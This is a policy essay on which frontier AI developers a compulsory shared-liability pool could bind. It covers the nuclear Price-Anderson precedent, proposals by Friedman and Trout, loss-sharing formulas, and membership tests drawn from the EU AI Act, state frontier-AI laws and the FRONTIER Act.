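# Which developers a mandatory frontier AI liability pool could bind

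## What a mandatory liability pool is and what its proposers say about membership

A liability pool is an arrangement under which several firms share the cost of damages that one of them owes. Since 2024, several writers have proposed a compulsory pool for developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable artificial intelligence systems at a given time. The developers would pay together for a catastrophe that one of them causes and cannot pay for alone. The proposals borrow heavily from the way the United States insures nuclear power stations. No country has created a pool of this kind. A developer that the law binds to the pool is a member, and any other developer is an outsider. Because a pool can collect only from its members, who they are matters at least as much as how they would pay.

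### When one firm's money runs out

Tort law makes companies pay for the injuries they cause, which gives them a reason to be careful. That reason weakens once the possible damages exceed everything a company owns. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court would award.

In an invented example, Lab C has $30 billion in assets and insurance, and one of its systems could cause a $70 billion disaster. A $500 million safety measure would lower the chance of that disaster by one percentage point. The measure would save society an expected $700 million (1% of $70 billion), so it is worth its price. But it would save Lab C only an expected $300 million (1% of $30 billion), because the lab would go bankrupt before paying the full damages. If Lab C considers only its own finances, it will decline the measure. If the disaster then happens, $40 billion of the victims'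 losses will go unpaid. The amount still unpaid after the responsible firm's own money and insurance are spent is called the residual loss.

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, thinks an AI system could help someone cause a disaster worse than Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion in damage, or the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. He thinks that probably no AI company could cover damages of that size alone.

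Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considered a smaller loss and got a more mixed answer. He asked which companies could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most he believes commercial insurers could cover for one firm. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic fell in between, because investors might either put in more money after a disaster or pull out. His company figures come from mid-2025 and the industry has grown very fast since, so his assessment of OpenAI and Anthropic may already be out of date. Newer figures are less likely to change how much the answer depends on the assumed loss, since Alphabet can absorb $20 billion but not $16 trillion.

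Ordinary insurance closes little of the gap. Insurers who specialise in AI put the potential liabilities of the biggest AI companies in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. The reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy covering errors by AI models, with a limit of up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the cover the largest companies need "just doesn't exist on planet Earth", though they would willingly buy billions of dollars of it.

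A pool makes other companies pay the damages that the first company can't cover. In the invented case, this doesn't change C's own calculation, because C still loses at most $30 billion. But C's competitors could now have to pay the other $40 billion, so together they can expect to save $400 million if C buys the safety measure. With C's own expected saving of $300 million, the measure is again worth more to the industry than it costs. The pool therefore affects safety only through the competitors, who have to find out what C is doing and have some means of making C change it.

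Friedman expects firms that are exposed to each other's failures to negotiate safety practices, commission outside audits and share the tools that keep AI systems under control. He would write an antitrust exemption into the statute so that competitors could talk to each other without fear of prosecution. He also addresses moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else bears the cost. He points out that a judgment-proof firm, which can't pay the damages it might owe, already takes risks at other people's expense, and that under present law the victims bear the cost. A pool would move that cost to competitors, who are in a better position to object.

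In 2024, Trout treated judgment-proofness as the main reason to intervene. By the end of 2025 he had concluded, to his own surprise, that other distortions matter at least as much: the race for market share, safety research that benefits rivals who did not pay for it, and founders who underestimate the danger. He doubts that the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash at all times.

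This disagreement affects who should be in the pool. If the purpose is to compensate victims, the pool needs rich members, whether or not they are dangerous. If the purpose is to restore the incentive that bankruptcy removes, the pool most needs the firms with the least money to contribute. If the purpose is joint work on frontier safety, a few leading laboratories may be enough.

### The nuclear model

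The Price-Anderson Act is the working example of a compulsory pool. The US Congress passed it in 1957 because private insurers would not offer the young nuclear industry enough cover. The act funds compensation for an accident in layers.

The operator of a nuclear power station must first buy private liability insurance, and since January 2024 the required amount has been $500 million per site. One body, American Nuclear Insurers, supplies this cover on behalf of a group of insurance companies. According to Trout, it employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants regularly and bases each plant's premium partly on the results.

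If an accident costs more than $500 million, the operators of all large reactors owe a retrospective assessment, a payment due after a disaster instead of before it. They split the excess equally among the reactors, regardless of fault, up to a ceiling of about $158 million per reactor since the 2023 inflation adjustment. With roughly 95 reactors in the scheme, this second layer comes to about $15 billion. Operators would pay in instalments, up to a yearly limit. Small reactors are exempt from this layer.

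The two layers together provide about $15.5 billion, which is also the cap on what the operators owe. If an accident costs more, Congress has committed only to considering further help for the victims. The cap is valuable to the members, and it distinguishes this arrangement from one in which competitors would cover whatever the responsible firm cannot.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, calls the nuclear regime a successful precedent. Most of his evidence concerns supervision by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which utilities inspect one another and share good practice. Utilities must belong to the Institute to insure with the industry's mutual insurer, which is owned and governed by the firms it insures. The Institute once brought about the removal of a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer by taking warnings the utility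 had ignored to its board and the federal regulator, which is the sort of leverage Lab C's competitors would need.

It is less clear that sharing accident costs produced the leverage. Congress added the retrospective assessment in 1975, but the utilities didn't found the Institute until 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island had frightened the public and brought the threat of much harsher regulation. Trout counts risk pooling among the features that made self-regulation work there, but he also lists peer pressure, fragile public trust and the standing threat of government action, so the contribution of pooling is hard to isolate. The second layer has also never been needed. Claims from Three Mile Island stayed within the first, so nobody knows how smoothly the operators would pay $15 billion for a competitor's accident.

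Reactors were also easier for insurers to study than AI models are. According to the newsletter aashishreddy, reactor designs were fairly stable, physics limited how they could fail, and earlier incidents supplied data. For a pool, though, the most important difference is that running a power reactor in the United States requires a federal licence, whereas no comparable licence exists for training an AI model. Financial protection is a condition of holding the reactor licence, so the regulator has a complete list of who must pay.

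### Whom the proposals would bind

In a 2024 paper, Trout proposes making "developers of frontier foundation models" liable for Critical AI Occurrences, his term for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have done so, and requiring all these developers to carry insurance. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that its developer or others can adapt to many tasks. A statute might identify a Critical AI Occurrence by the amount of money lost, the kind of technical failure, the kind of threat, or the things damaged, such as power grids and other critical infrastructure. Liability would be strict, so a victim would not need to prove carelessness, and exclusive, so the developer would be liable but businesses using its model would not. Liability would also be capped, and Trout suggests that a cap far above $200 billion would reduce activity without making anyone more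 careful.

That is a duty to insure, which need not create a pool of developers. Trout expected insurance companies to pool their own money, as the nuclear insurers did. Each lab would then pay premiums, the insurers would pay for disasters, and no lab would owe anything for another lab's mistake. The labs would share each other's losses only if they insured themselves through a mutual, which Trout mentioned in 2024 as one way to keep a monopoly insurer in check.

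By 2025 the mutual had become his first choice, and he had narrowed the group to "only a few foundation model developers – those at the very frontier". Each would have to carry about $2 billion or more in cover for specified catastrophes, with no exclusions for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm or for the failure of critical infrastructure. He rejects a broader mandate that would include many smaller developers and the businesses that deploy their models, with limits of around $100 million. He argues that insurers would then spread low-limit cover across many customers and wait to learn about the risk from losses, whereas a few very large policies would justify the cost of studying each lab closely.

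Trout allows in his footnotes that the required cover might vary with a company's level of activity, which could make it affordable for smaller developers if lawmakers decided to bind them too. He does not say where the line falls between a developer at the frontier and one just behind it.

Even a narrow mandate to insure could leave the richest developers outside the pool, because many large corporations own a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A company such as Microsoft could meet the mandate by taking out a policy with its own captive. Trout would therefore bar pure captives, and he would accept only insurers with a strong financial rating. He would then let the labs choose between forming a mutual and facing a joint underwriting association, a body through which the state makes insurance companies cover the risk together, probably at a higher price. Based on conversations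 with insurers, he judges that the ordinary market would fail for cover much above $500 million per policy, which is why the state would have to intervene. The frontier labs would pay for each other's losses only if they formed the mutual, since insurers would carry the risk in a joint underwriting association.

Friedman's plan needs no insurer. If a frontier AI firm causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, "all other firms in the industry" cover the rest. Read literally, this binds far more companies than Trout's mandate. Earlier in the same article, however, Friedman describes a regime that would hold "frontier AI companies" jointly liable. The difference is large, because a company that builds products on a modest model of its own belongs to the AI industry but is not a frontier company. The pool pays when a *frontier* firm causes the catastrophe, so victims of a catastrophe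 caused by a small or obscure developer might have no claim on the pool, even if every AI firm had to contribute to it.

Friedman took his design from state insurance guaranty associations, which pay the policyholders of failed insurers and then collect the money from the surviving ones. Membership there also depends on a licence, since an insurer must belong to the association to sell policies in a state. He is aware that AI offers no such easy test. Writing about regulation more generally, he warns that a rule tied to a fixed number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, could soon miss smaller models with dangerous abilities. The same objection applies to any pool that uses such a number to decide who joins.

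*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) covers the insurance of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and considers catastrophes separately. If the liability would otherwise bankrupt the responsible company, a shared-liability law could spread the remainder over "the rest of the industry", though the paper does not specify which companies that includes. It also lists a mutual of frontier model developers among the possible instruments, alongside catastrophe bonds and government backstops. It argues that competitors have a reason to share the costs, because a disaster on the scale of Three Mile Island would damage the reputation of all frontier companies.

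In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (September 2026), Trout, Kvist and Dattani argued for a mutual insurer that would enforce standards, review incidents among peers and pool safety research, with the money of "frontier AI companies" at stake. They object to ordinary liability because courts are slow and most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, with no expert investigation of what went wrong. On this view, the mutual is useful partly because it would investigate incidents, and a developer outside it would avoid peer review as well as payments.

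Kvist, Dattani and Trout all work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance firm that Kvist and Dattani helped to found, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Trout joined later as a research fellow. He discloses in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that he finished his earlier research before joining and that the company did not pay for it. A law requiring AI developers to insure would enlarge the firm's market, which is a reason to check their claims about what insurers can achieve against other evidence, including the nuclear record.

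### How a pool would divide the bill

Friedman would divide the residual loss in proportion to each company's riskiness. The rule is short:

*a member's share = (its weight ÷ the sum of the paying members' weights) × the residual loss*

A member's weight represents how much risk it creates. Suppose a pool has five members, with weights of 30 for Lab A, 25 for B, 20 for C, 15 for D and 10 for E. Lab C causes the disaster from the earlier example, spends everything it has and leaves a residual loss of $40 billion. C cannot pay any more, so only the other four members' weights count, and they add up to 80.

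| Paying member | Weight | Part of the paying weight | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 37.5% | $15 billion |
| B | 25 | 31.25% | $12.5 billion |
| D | 15 | 18.75% | $7.5 billion |
| E | 10 | 12.5% | $5 billion |

What a member owes also depends on which other developers are in the pool. If E had stayed outside it, the same loss would have been divided across a total weight of 70, and A would have owed about $17.1 billion. Every member therefore has a financial interest in bringing more developers into the pool.

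Price-Anderson follows the same rule with a simpler weight, the number of large reactors a company operates, and adds a ceiling. With a ceiling of $10 billion per lab in the example, A and B would pay $10 billion each, D and E would still owe $7.5 billion and $5 billion, and victims would bear the remaining $7.5 billion of the loss.

How much each developer owes depends on what the weight measures. Friedman suggests a formula based on computing power, parameter count and revenue from AI products. His model is the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which charges American banks for deposit insurance according to financial and risk measures. He wants safer companies to pay less, but all three of his inputs measure size. If Lab A doubled its spending on safety tests, none of them would change, and it would still owe $15 billion. Trout concedes a similar limit for insurance premiums on AI,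 since rough measures such as the scale of operations may discourage a company from doing too much of a risky activity without leading it to take more care. Still, a regulator can check inputs of this kind, which is an advantage over a finer measure of danger.

The size of the residual loss depends on when the other firms start to pay. Under Friedman's simplest rule, exhaustion, competitors owe nothing until the responsible firm has spent all it has, which keeps that firm's incentive to prevent harm as strong as its wealth allows. He is not sure the rule suits AI, because a lab's failure could scatter its staff and leave its technology with less scrupulous owners. As alternative triggers, he mentions a fixed sum, a percentage of the firm's capacity, or a decision by a public authority. The rescued firm might have to repay the others over time, as it would a loan.

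The formula also does not account for the risk that a lab cannot pay a retrospective assessment. Lab E would owe $5 billion just after a catastrophe had shaken confidence in every AI company, and if investors abandoned the industry, E might be unable to raise the money. A, B and D would then have to cover E's unpaid share, or the victims would bear the loss. A mutual that collects premiums in advance would already hold some of the money, although it would need many years of premiums from five labs to build up $40 billion.

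### Where the law stands

No statute requires any AI developer to pay for another's catastrophe. The closest the leading companies have come to a joint undertaking is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the companies agree to maintain internal controls over their models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of the results. They also agree to meet regularly to develop common standards.

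The accord is voluntary. It sets no penalties and names no supervising agency, and none of its four layers of control includes a promise to pay for damage. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* says the Federal Trade Commission might enforce the accord indirectly by acting against a company that breaks its public promises. The Hindustan Times article reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a new White House AI task force, has suggested that insurers could also put pressure on companies. If a company's own controls found a safety problem, he suggests, an insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover its executives against personal liability. Both routes would hold a company to account only for its own conduct. Some industry officials want the government to back AI liabilities, which would move at least part of the residual loss to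 taxpayers.

The six signatories are an odd set of possible pool members. Nvidia mainly makes chips, and Microsoft and Amazon, two of the four companies that Trout judged most able to pay a $20 billion claim, did not sign. Signing was voluntary, and nothing in the accord would stop a signatory from leaving.

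## The legal tests that could decide who must join

An AI liability pool would need a membership test, a legal rule that decides which developers must join, in place of the reactor licence. The European Union and three American states already define which developers must publish safety plans, report incidents or assess their models for severe risks, and a bill in the US Congress would do the same nationally. These definitions could serve as membership tests, and anyone drafting a pool statute would probably start from their wording. They sort developers by the computing power behind a model, by computing power and revenue together, by the developer's spending, or by an official judgment about what a model can do.

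### Training compute alone

The simplest test is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, known as floating-point operations or FLOP. A legal cutoff based on this number is called a compute threshold. The EU AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. DLA Piper (2025) contrasts this with California's threshold of 10^26, which is ten times as large and also appeared in President Biden's since-rescinded executive order on AI.

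As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, which places it in the category of models with systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, which the Commission can accept or reject. The Commission can also change the threshold as the technology changes. Because the presumption applies to the model, it doesn't depend on the developer's revenue or how the developer is divided into subsidiaries.

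Developers and regulators have to agree on what computing power to count before they can apply a single numerical threshold. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists some of the difficulties. OpenAI's training methods rely heavily on synthetic data, which other models generate, and a statute could include or exclude the computing power used to generate it. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so a rule must specify whether the repeated work counts twice. If a model keeps learning after its release, everything it does for customers might count as training.

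Suppose a lab uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP on a successful run, 8 × 10^24 on synthetic data and 5 × 10^24 on work it had to repeat. The successful run alone is below California's threshold, but the total of 1.03 × 10^26 is above it. Ball and Ramakrishnan think questions about which compute to count would tempt companies to keep their models just under the threshold, and that regulators might respond with burdensome audits. States with nearly identical statutes could also count compute differently, so a model could qualify in one state but not in another.

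The 10^26 FLOP threshold is only a rough guide to danger. No research shows that models become especially hazardous at that level. Supporters of an earlier California bill chose it to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more ordinary models, while newer training methods let some very capable models stay below it.

### Compute plus revenue

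California, New York and Illinois use the higher compute threshold and add a revenue test for the heavier duties. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. The text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. A frontier developer is a person who has trained or started training such a model and has used or intends to use that much computing power. It becomes a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

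Every frontier developer in California must publish basic facts about a new model and report critical safety incidents. Only large developers must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The legislature wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but it acknowledged in the statute that their models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

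The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing power for such training, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. It also covered some smaller models with similar capabilities if their computing costs exceeded $5 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment then replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with a revenue-based one. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's two thresholds, has no clause for smaller models and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The change excludes well-funded labs with little revenue, which the old test could have covered.

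Illinois adopted the same numbers in SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. It goes further than the other two laws by requiring an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the filing duty starts in January 2027 and the safety plan and audit duties start in January 2028. The law firm regards the three statutes together as a de facto national standard because the leading developers will offer their models in all three states.

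In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 FLOP, and nothing in the definitions ends that status. Its status as a large developer can change every January because it depends on the previous year's revenue. A lab with revenue of $600 million in 2027 would be large throughout 2028. If its revenue fell to $400 million in 2028, it would stop being large in 2029, even if customers were still running its models. A pool that used this revenue test would lose a member whose old models could still cause a disaster, unless the statute kept former members liable for what they had released.

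The three laws define an affiliate as anyone who controls the developer, anyone the developer controls, and anyone who shares a controlling owner with it. An investor with a large stake but no control would not count. The laws add affiliates' revenue to the developer's, which stops a rich company from avoiding a revenue test by putting its lab in a subsidiary that sells nothing. But this does not make the parent company a frontier developer. A pool with the same definitions could require the subsidiary to join because of its parent's revenue, yet bill only the subsidiary, which might own very little. Lawmakers would have to make the parent responsible as well.

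California's affiliate rule also covers only revenue, not compute. Two sister companies could each carry out part of a training run and then dispute whether either had used 10^26 FLOP itself. New York and Illinois leave less room for this dispute because they define a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert.

California relies on developers to recognise that its law covers them. New York bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement names the company's main owners and must be renewed every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. The office publishes a list of those who have filed and divides its running costs among them pro rata. The engrossed text of the Illinois General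 Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has nearly the same system, with annual renewal. These filing systems are the closest that American AI law comes to a compulsory pool, since they produce a list of developers who must share costs, though only administrative ones.

In New York, a developer that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day plus the payments it owes, after notice and a hearing at which it could dispute that the law covers it. In California, the Department of Technology must reconsider the definitions every year from 2027 and send recommendations to the legislature. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A pool would need a predictable, simple and verifiable test even more than a reporting law does.

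### A developer's size or spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that build the most powerful models rather than individual models. Their sample statute covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The spending must go towards models with broad abilities, trained on large and varied datasets. They argue that companies and their budgets change more slowly than models do, so lawmakers would rarely need to rewrite the test. A high spending threshold would also exclude start-ups.

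Because the test includes developers that "plan to spend" above the threshold, a new lab with $2 billion to spend would join the pool in its first year, long before a revenue test based on past sales could cover it. The lab would leave once both its past and planned spending fell below the threshold.

The evidence would come mainly from company accounts, which courts and auditors know how to read. A company like Meta uses its data centres for advertising as well as for training models, so it would have to decide how much of the cost to count as AI research, and a regulator might disagree. A developer could also split its spending among several companies so that none reached $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the law already has remedies for this, including common-control tests in banking and veil piercing, by which a court holds owners responsible for their company's obligations.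 They expect bad-faith evasion to be easy to spot because there are so few firms at the frontier. Veil piercing would be especially useful to a pool because it would let the pool collect from the owners, though courts would probably apply it only after a dispute.

Congress is considering a test of this kind. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft that, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), copied the states' combination of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, uses tiers of revenue and spending instead. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a developer is in the large tier if it has gross revenue above $50 million and qualifying expenditure of at least $1 billion. The very large tier requires revenue above $5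 billion and expenditure of at least $10 billion. Each tier adds duties to those of the tier below. A statement in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* says that tying coverage to substantial AI research investment lets smaller innovators avoid unnecessary red tape.

The federal revenue threshold is a tenth of the states' $500 million, so many fewer well-funded labs would escape the large tier for lack of sales, though a lab with no product still would. The bill also has stronger enforcement than the state laws. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". A similar power to suspend companies that refused to pay an assessment would give a pool more leverage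 than a daily fine.

The bill has not yet had a hearing. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Obernolte hopes for one in November and that Trahan's office expects the bill to federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress passed the bill, a pool statute that relied only on the state definitions could lose its membership test.

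### Capability or official designation

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also lets the Commission designate a model as having systemic risk regardless of compute, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the number of parameters, the training data, test results and the number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, so a designation can end.

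Designation would let a regulator add a developer whose model was cheap to train but dangerous. The regulator would need evidence of the danger, and the developer usually has most of it. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law triggered by dangerous capabilities would discourage companies from looking for them. A pool would discourage them more, because a lab that tested its model and found that it helped with biological weapons would be giving the regulator grounds to make it help pay for disasters its competitors cause.

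They add that a model's abilities are hardest to judge during training, when some of the risks first appear. They would still consider a narrow trigger for systems that clearly show certain highly dangerous capabilities. This trigger might supplement a spending or compute test by occasionally adding developers that test missed. Membership would otherwise not depend on what developers discovered about their own models.

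### How the tests sort six developers

Developers seldom publish their training compute, so most counts depend on estimates. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. Far fewer had passed 10^26, though Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 3 was one of them. Both numbers will have grown since. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of companies developing frontier systems in the United States at five to ten in mid-2025. New York's list will give an official count of large frontier developers active in the state, provided they file.

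Some individual figures are public. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, and Epoch estimated about 2 × 10^25 for Mistral Large 2. DeepSeek published enough about V3, released in December 2024, to allow a rough estimate. A common approximation is six operations per active parameter per token (a word or part of a word) of training data. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, V3 comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. These are old models, and the companies' newer ones may have used much more compute.

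The table also includes an invented developer, Lab F, which spends $2 billion a year on AI research and earns $10 million. It has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and offers it to a few customers in Europe and the United States. "Open" means that the public figures are not enough to give an answer.

| Developer | EU compute test (10^25) | State test for large developers (10^26 and $500 million revenue) | Sample $1 billion spending test | FRONTIER Act tier | EU designation |
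|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Above (estimate) | Large (estimate) | Above (estimate) | Very large (estimate) | Not needed |
| Anthropic | Above (estimate) | Large (estimate) | Above (estimate) | At least large (estimate) | Not needed |
| Meta | Above (published) | Revenue passes; compute open | Above (estimate) | Very large (estimate) | Not needed |
| Mistral | Above (estimate) | Open | Open | Open | Not needed if the compute estimate is right |
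| DeepSeek | V3 below (estimate); newer models open | Open | Open | Open | Could bring it in |
| Lab F | Above | Frontier developer, but not large | Above | Below large | Not needed |

OpenAI and Anthropic qualify under every test, and Mondaq cites them as examples of companies the June draft would have covered. The unresolved cases matter more. DeepSeek shares a controlling owner with the hedge fund High-Flyer, so High-Flyer's revenue would count towards the states' $500 million threshold, but the combined figure is not public. A pool authority would need the power to demand such figures, which might be hard to use against a company abroad.

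Whether Lab F must join depends on which test is used. It trained a model well past every compute threshold and spends twice as much as the sample spending test requires, but its sales are too low to trigger the states' heavier duties or put it in the FRONTIER Act's large tier. It also could not pay a large claim, so including it would be particularly important for a pool meant to deter.

### From publishing reports to paying damages

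If New York wrongly treats a company as a large frontier developer, the company has to write some documents, file a statement and pay part of an office's costs. The same mistake in a liability pool might bankrupt it. In the earlier example of a $40 billion residual loss, Lab E would owe $5 billion even if it was in the pool only because a regulator had wrongly counted its synthetic data. Investors would take this risk into account even without a disaster. At a 0.5% chance of such a bill each year, E's expected cost would be $25 million a year.

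Wrongly leaving a company out also raises costs for the remaining members, who divide its share. Some errors in either direction are acceptable under a reporting law, because officials can correct the list the following year. After a catastrophe, though, E could gain $5 billion by proving that it was never a member of the pool, and Lab A could save about $2.1 billion by proving that E was. Victims might wait years while courts decided what counts as training compute.

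*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that specific rules give companies certainty but soon become outdated, while broad principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. It recommends starting mostly with principles for safe development, partly on the assumption that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. A developer can work with some uncertainty about what counts as a good safety test, but it would find it much harder to raise money if nobody could tell whether it shared its competitors' liabilities. This is a reason to favour precise rules on who must join the pool.

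A pool should therefore settle its membership before any disaster, with a published list and a deadline for objections. New York's list is a useful start, but its penalties would be far too weak for a pool. A lab that stayed off the list for a year would risk daily fines totaling $365,000, plus the payments it already owed. Under the same rule, a lab that hid from a pool and was discovered after a catastrophe would pay only a trivial fine on top of its $5 billion share. It would pay nothing if nobody discovered it, so hiding would almost always be worth the risk.

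The statute would also need to specify which date determines who pays. The states' revenue test would use 2027 revenue for a disaster in December 2028, but 2028 revenue for a demand for payment the following month. If the statute used the date of the demand, a lab whose revenue fell below the threshold in 2028 could avoid paying. Using the date of the disaster is safer, though it would still exempt a lab that had released the dangerous model two years earlier and had since lost most of its revenue.

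### Separate tests for membership and shares

Under a threshold test, a small difference between two developers can produce a large difference in what they owe. If the pool splits a $40 billion residual loss equally among eight paying members, a lab just over the threshold owes $5 billion and one just under it owes nothing. Every developer near the threshold then has a strong reason to stop growing or otherwise stay below it.

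One solution is to use a simple test to decide who joins and a finer measure to decide what each member pays. If shares were proportional to AI spending, and the paying members spent $50 billion a year in total, a member that spent $250 million would owe 0.5% of a $40 billion loss, or $200 million. That is still a lot for a small lab, but a mistake about its membership would be less ruinous. Regulators could also include more developers without charging them all as much as Google. Price-Anderson already separates the two decisions, using the licence to determine membership and the number of reactors to determine shares.

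The objections to using one test for membership and another for shares are partly practical. The pool would need two sets of figures, and companies would dispute and lobby over both tests. The measures can also work against each other. If 10^26 FLOP determined membership and AI revenue determined shares, Lab F would have to join but would owe almost nothing because it has so little AI revenue. The pool would pay for Lab F's disasters, while Lab F would have little reason to worry about those of other members. If shares followed the total revenue of a company and its affiliates, Meta's share would depend mostly on its advertising revenue, which has little to do with how dangerous its models are.

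A single measure can remove the cliff if it counts only the amount above the threshold:

*a member's weight = its yearly AI spending − $1 billion*

A lab that spent $1.1 billion would then have a weight of $100 million. If the paying members' weights added up to $50 billion, it would owe 0.2% of the loss, or $80 million. A lab that spent $990 million would owe nothing, and neither lab would gain much by crossing the threshold. This is simpler than two tests and gives developers less to argue about, but it ties membership to spending alone, so a dangerous model that cost little to develop would not bring its developer into the pool. It might also charge companies for safety research, because qualifying spending in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute includes any activity intended to develop or train an advanced model, and much safety work arguably fits that description.

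If a pool is meant to deter as well as compensate, using one test for who must join and another for each member's share is probably worth the extra disputes. A lab could qualify through either compute or spending, with designation for rare exceptions. Its share could depend on its AI spending after a deduction for audited safety work. Revenue is a poor basis for either decision because it measures how much a lab has sold, which is a weak guide to what its models could do.

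## Developers below the compute threshold

A compute threshold misses some capable developers today, and it will miss more as training a capable model takes less compute. A company that trains with far less than 10^26 FLOP could still produce a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. If membership in the pool depended on compute alone, this company would be left out.

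### How a developer can stay under the line

The simplest way to stay below the threshold is to train more efficiently. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, compares two of Alibaba's Qwen models released about seven and a half months apart. The later model used roughly a tenth of the training compute and did better on tests. Part of its advantage came from reasoning at length before it answered, but the base versions of the two models, which lacked the extra training for this, were very close in ability.

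A developer can also use distillation, which means training a smaller or cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an older language model, BERT, using 3% of its training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that this and similar kinds of reuse can reduce training compute by up to about tenfold. Recent cases are harder to confirm because developers seldom disclose how they made their training data. Epoch AI's article suggests that distillation may help explain how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 model within months. Estimates of training compute usually count only the smaller model and leave out the compute used for the stronger one.

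Developers can replace some training computation with computation at the time of use. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, worked through a problem before answering and did better with more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the much smaller o3-mini matched o1 in mathematics and coding a few months later, although it probably took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation on each answer can replace about 99% of the training compute. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26, at a much higher price per answer. That price may not stop an attacker. The MIRI analysis cites a study in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each, though a reader replied that running costs still matter for the hardest tasks.

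Adapting an existing model takes less compute than training one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that fine-tuning, or further training on selected data, typically uses less than 1% of the original compute. Google made Minerva by fine-tuning an existing model on mathematical material, which greatly improved its mathematics using less than 10% of the original compute. Pistillo and Villalobos note that fine-tuning usually sharpens particular skills and adds little general ability. This limits the loophole, but a particular skill may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Another firm could also fine-tune a model whose weights are public, and whether it would then have to join the pool depends on how the law treats people who modify open models.

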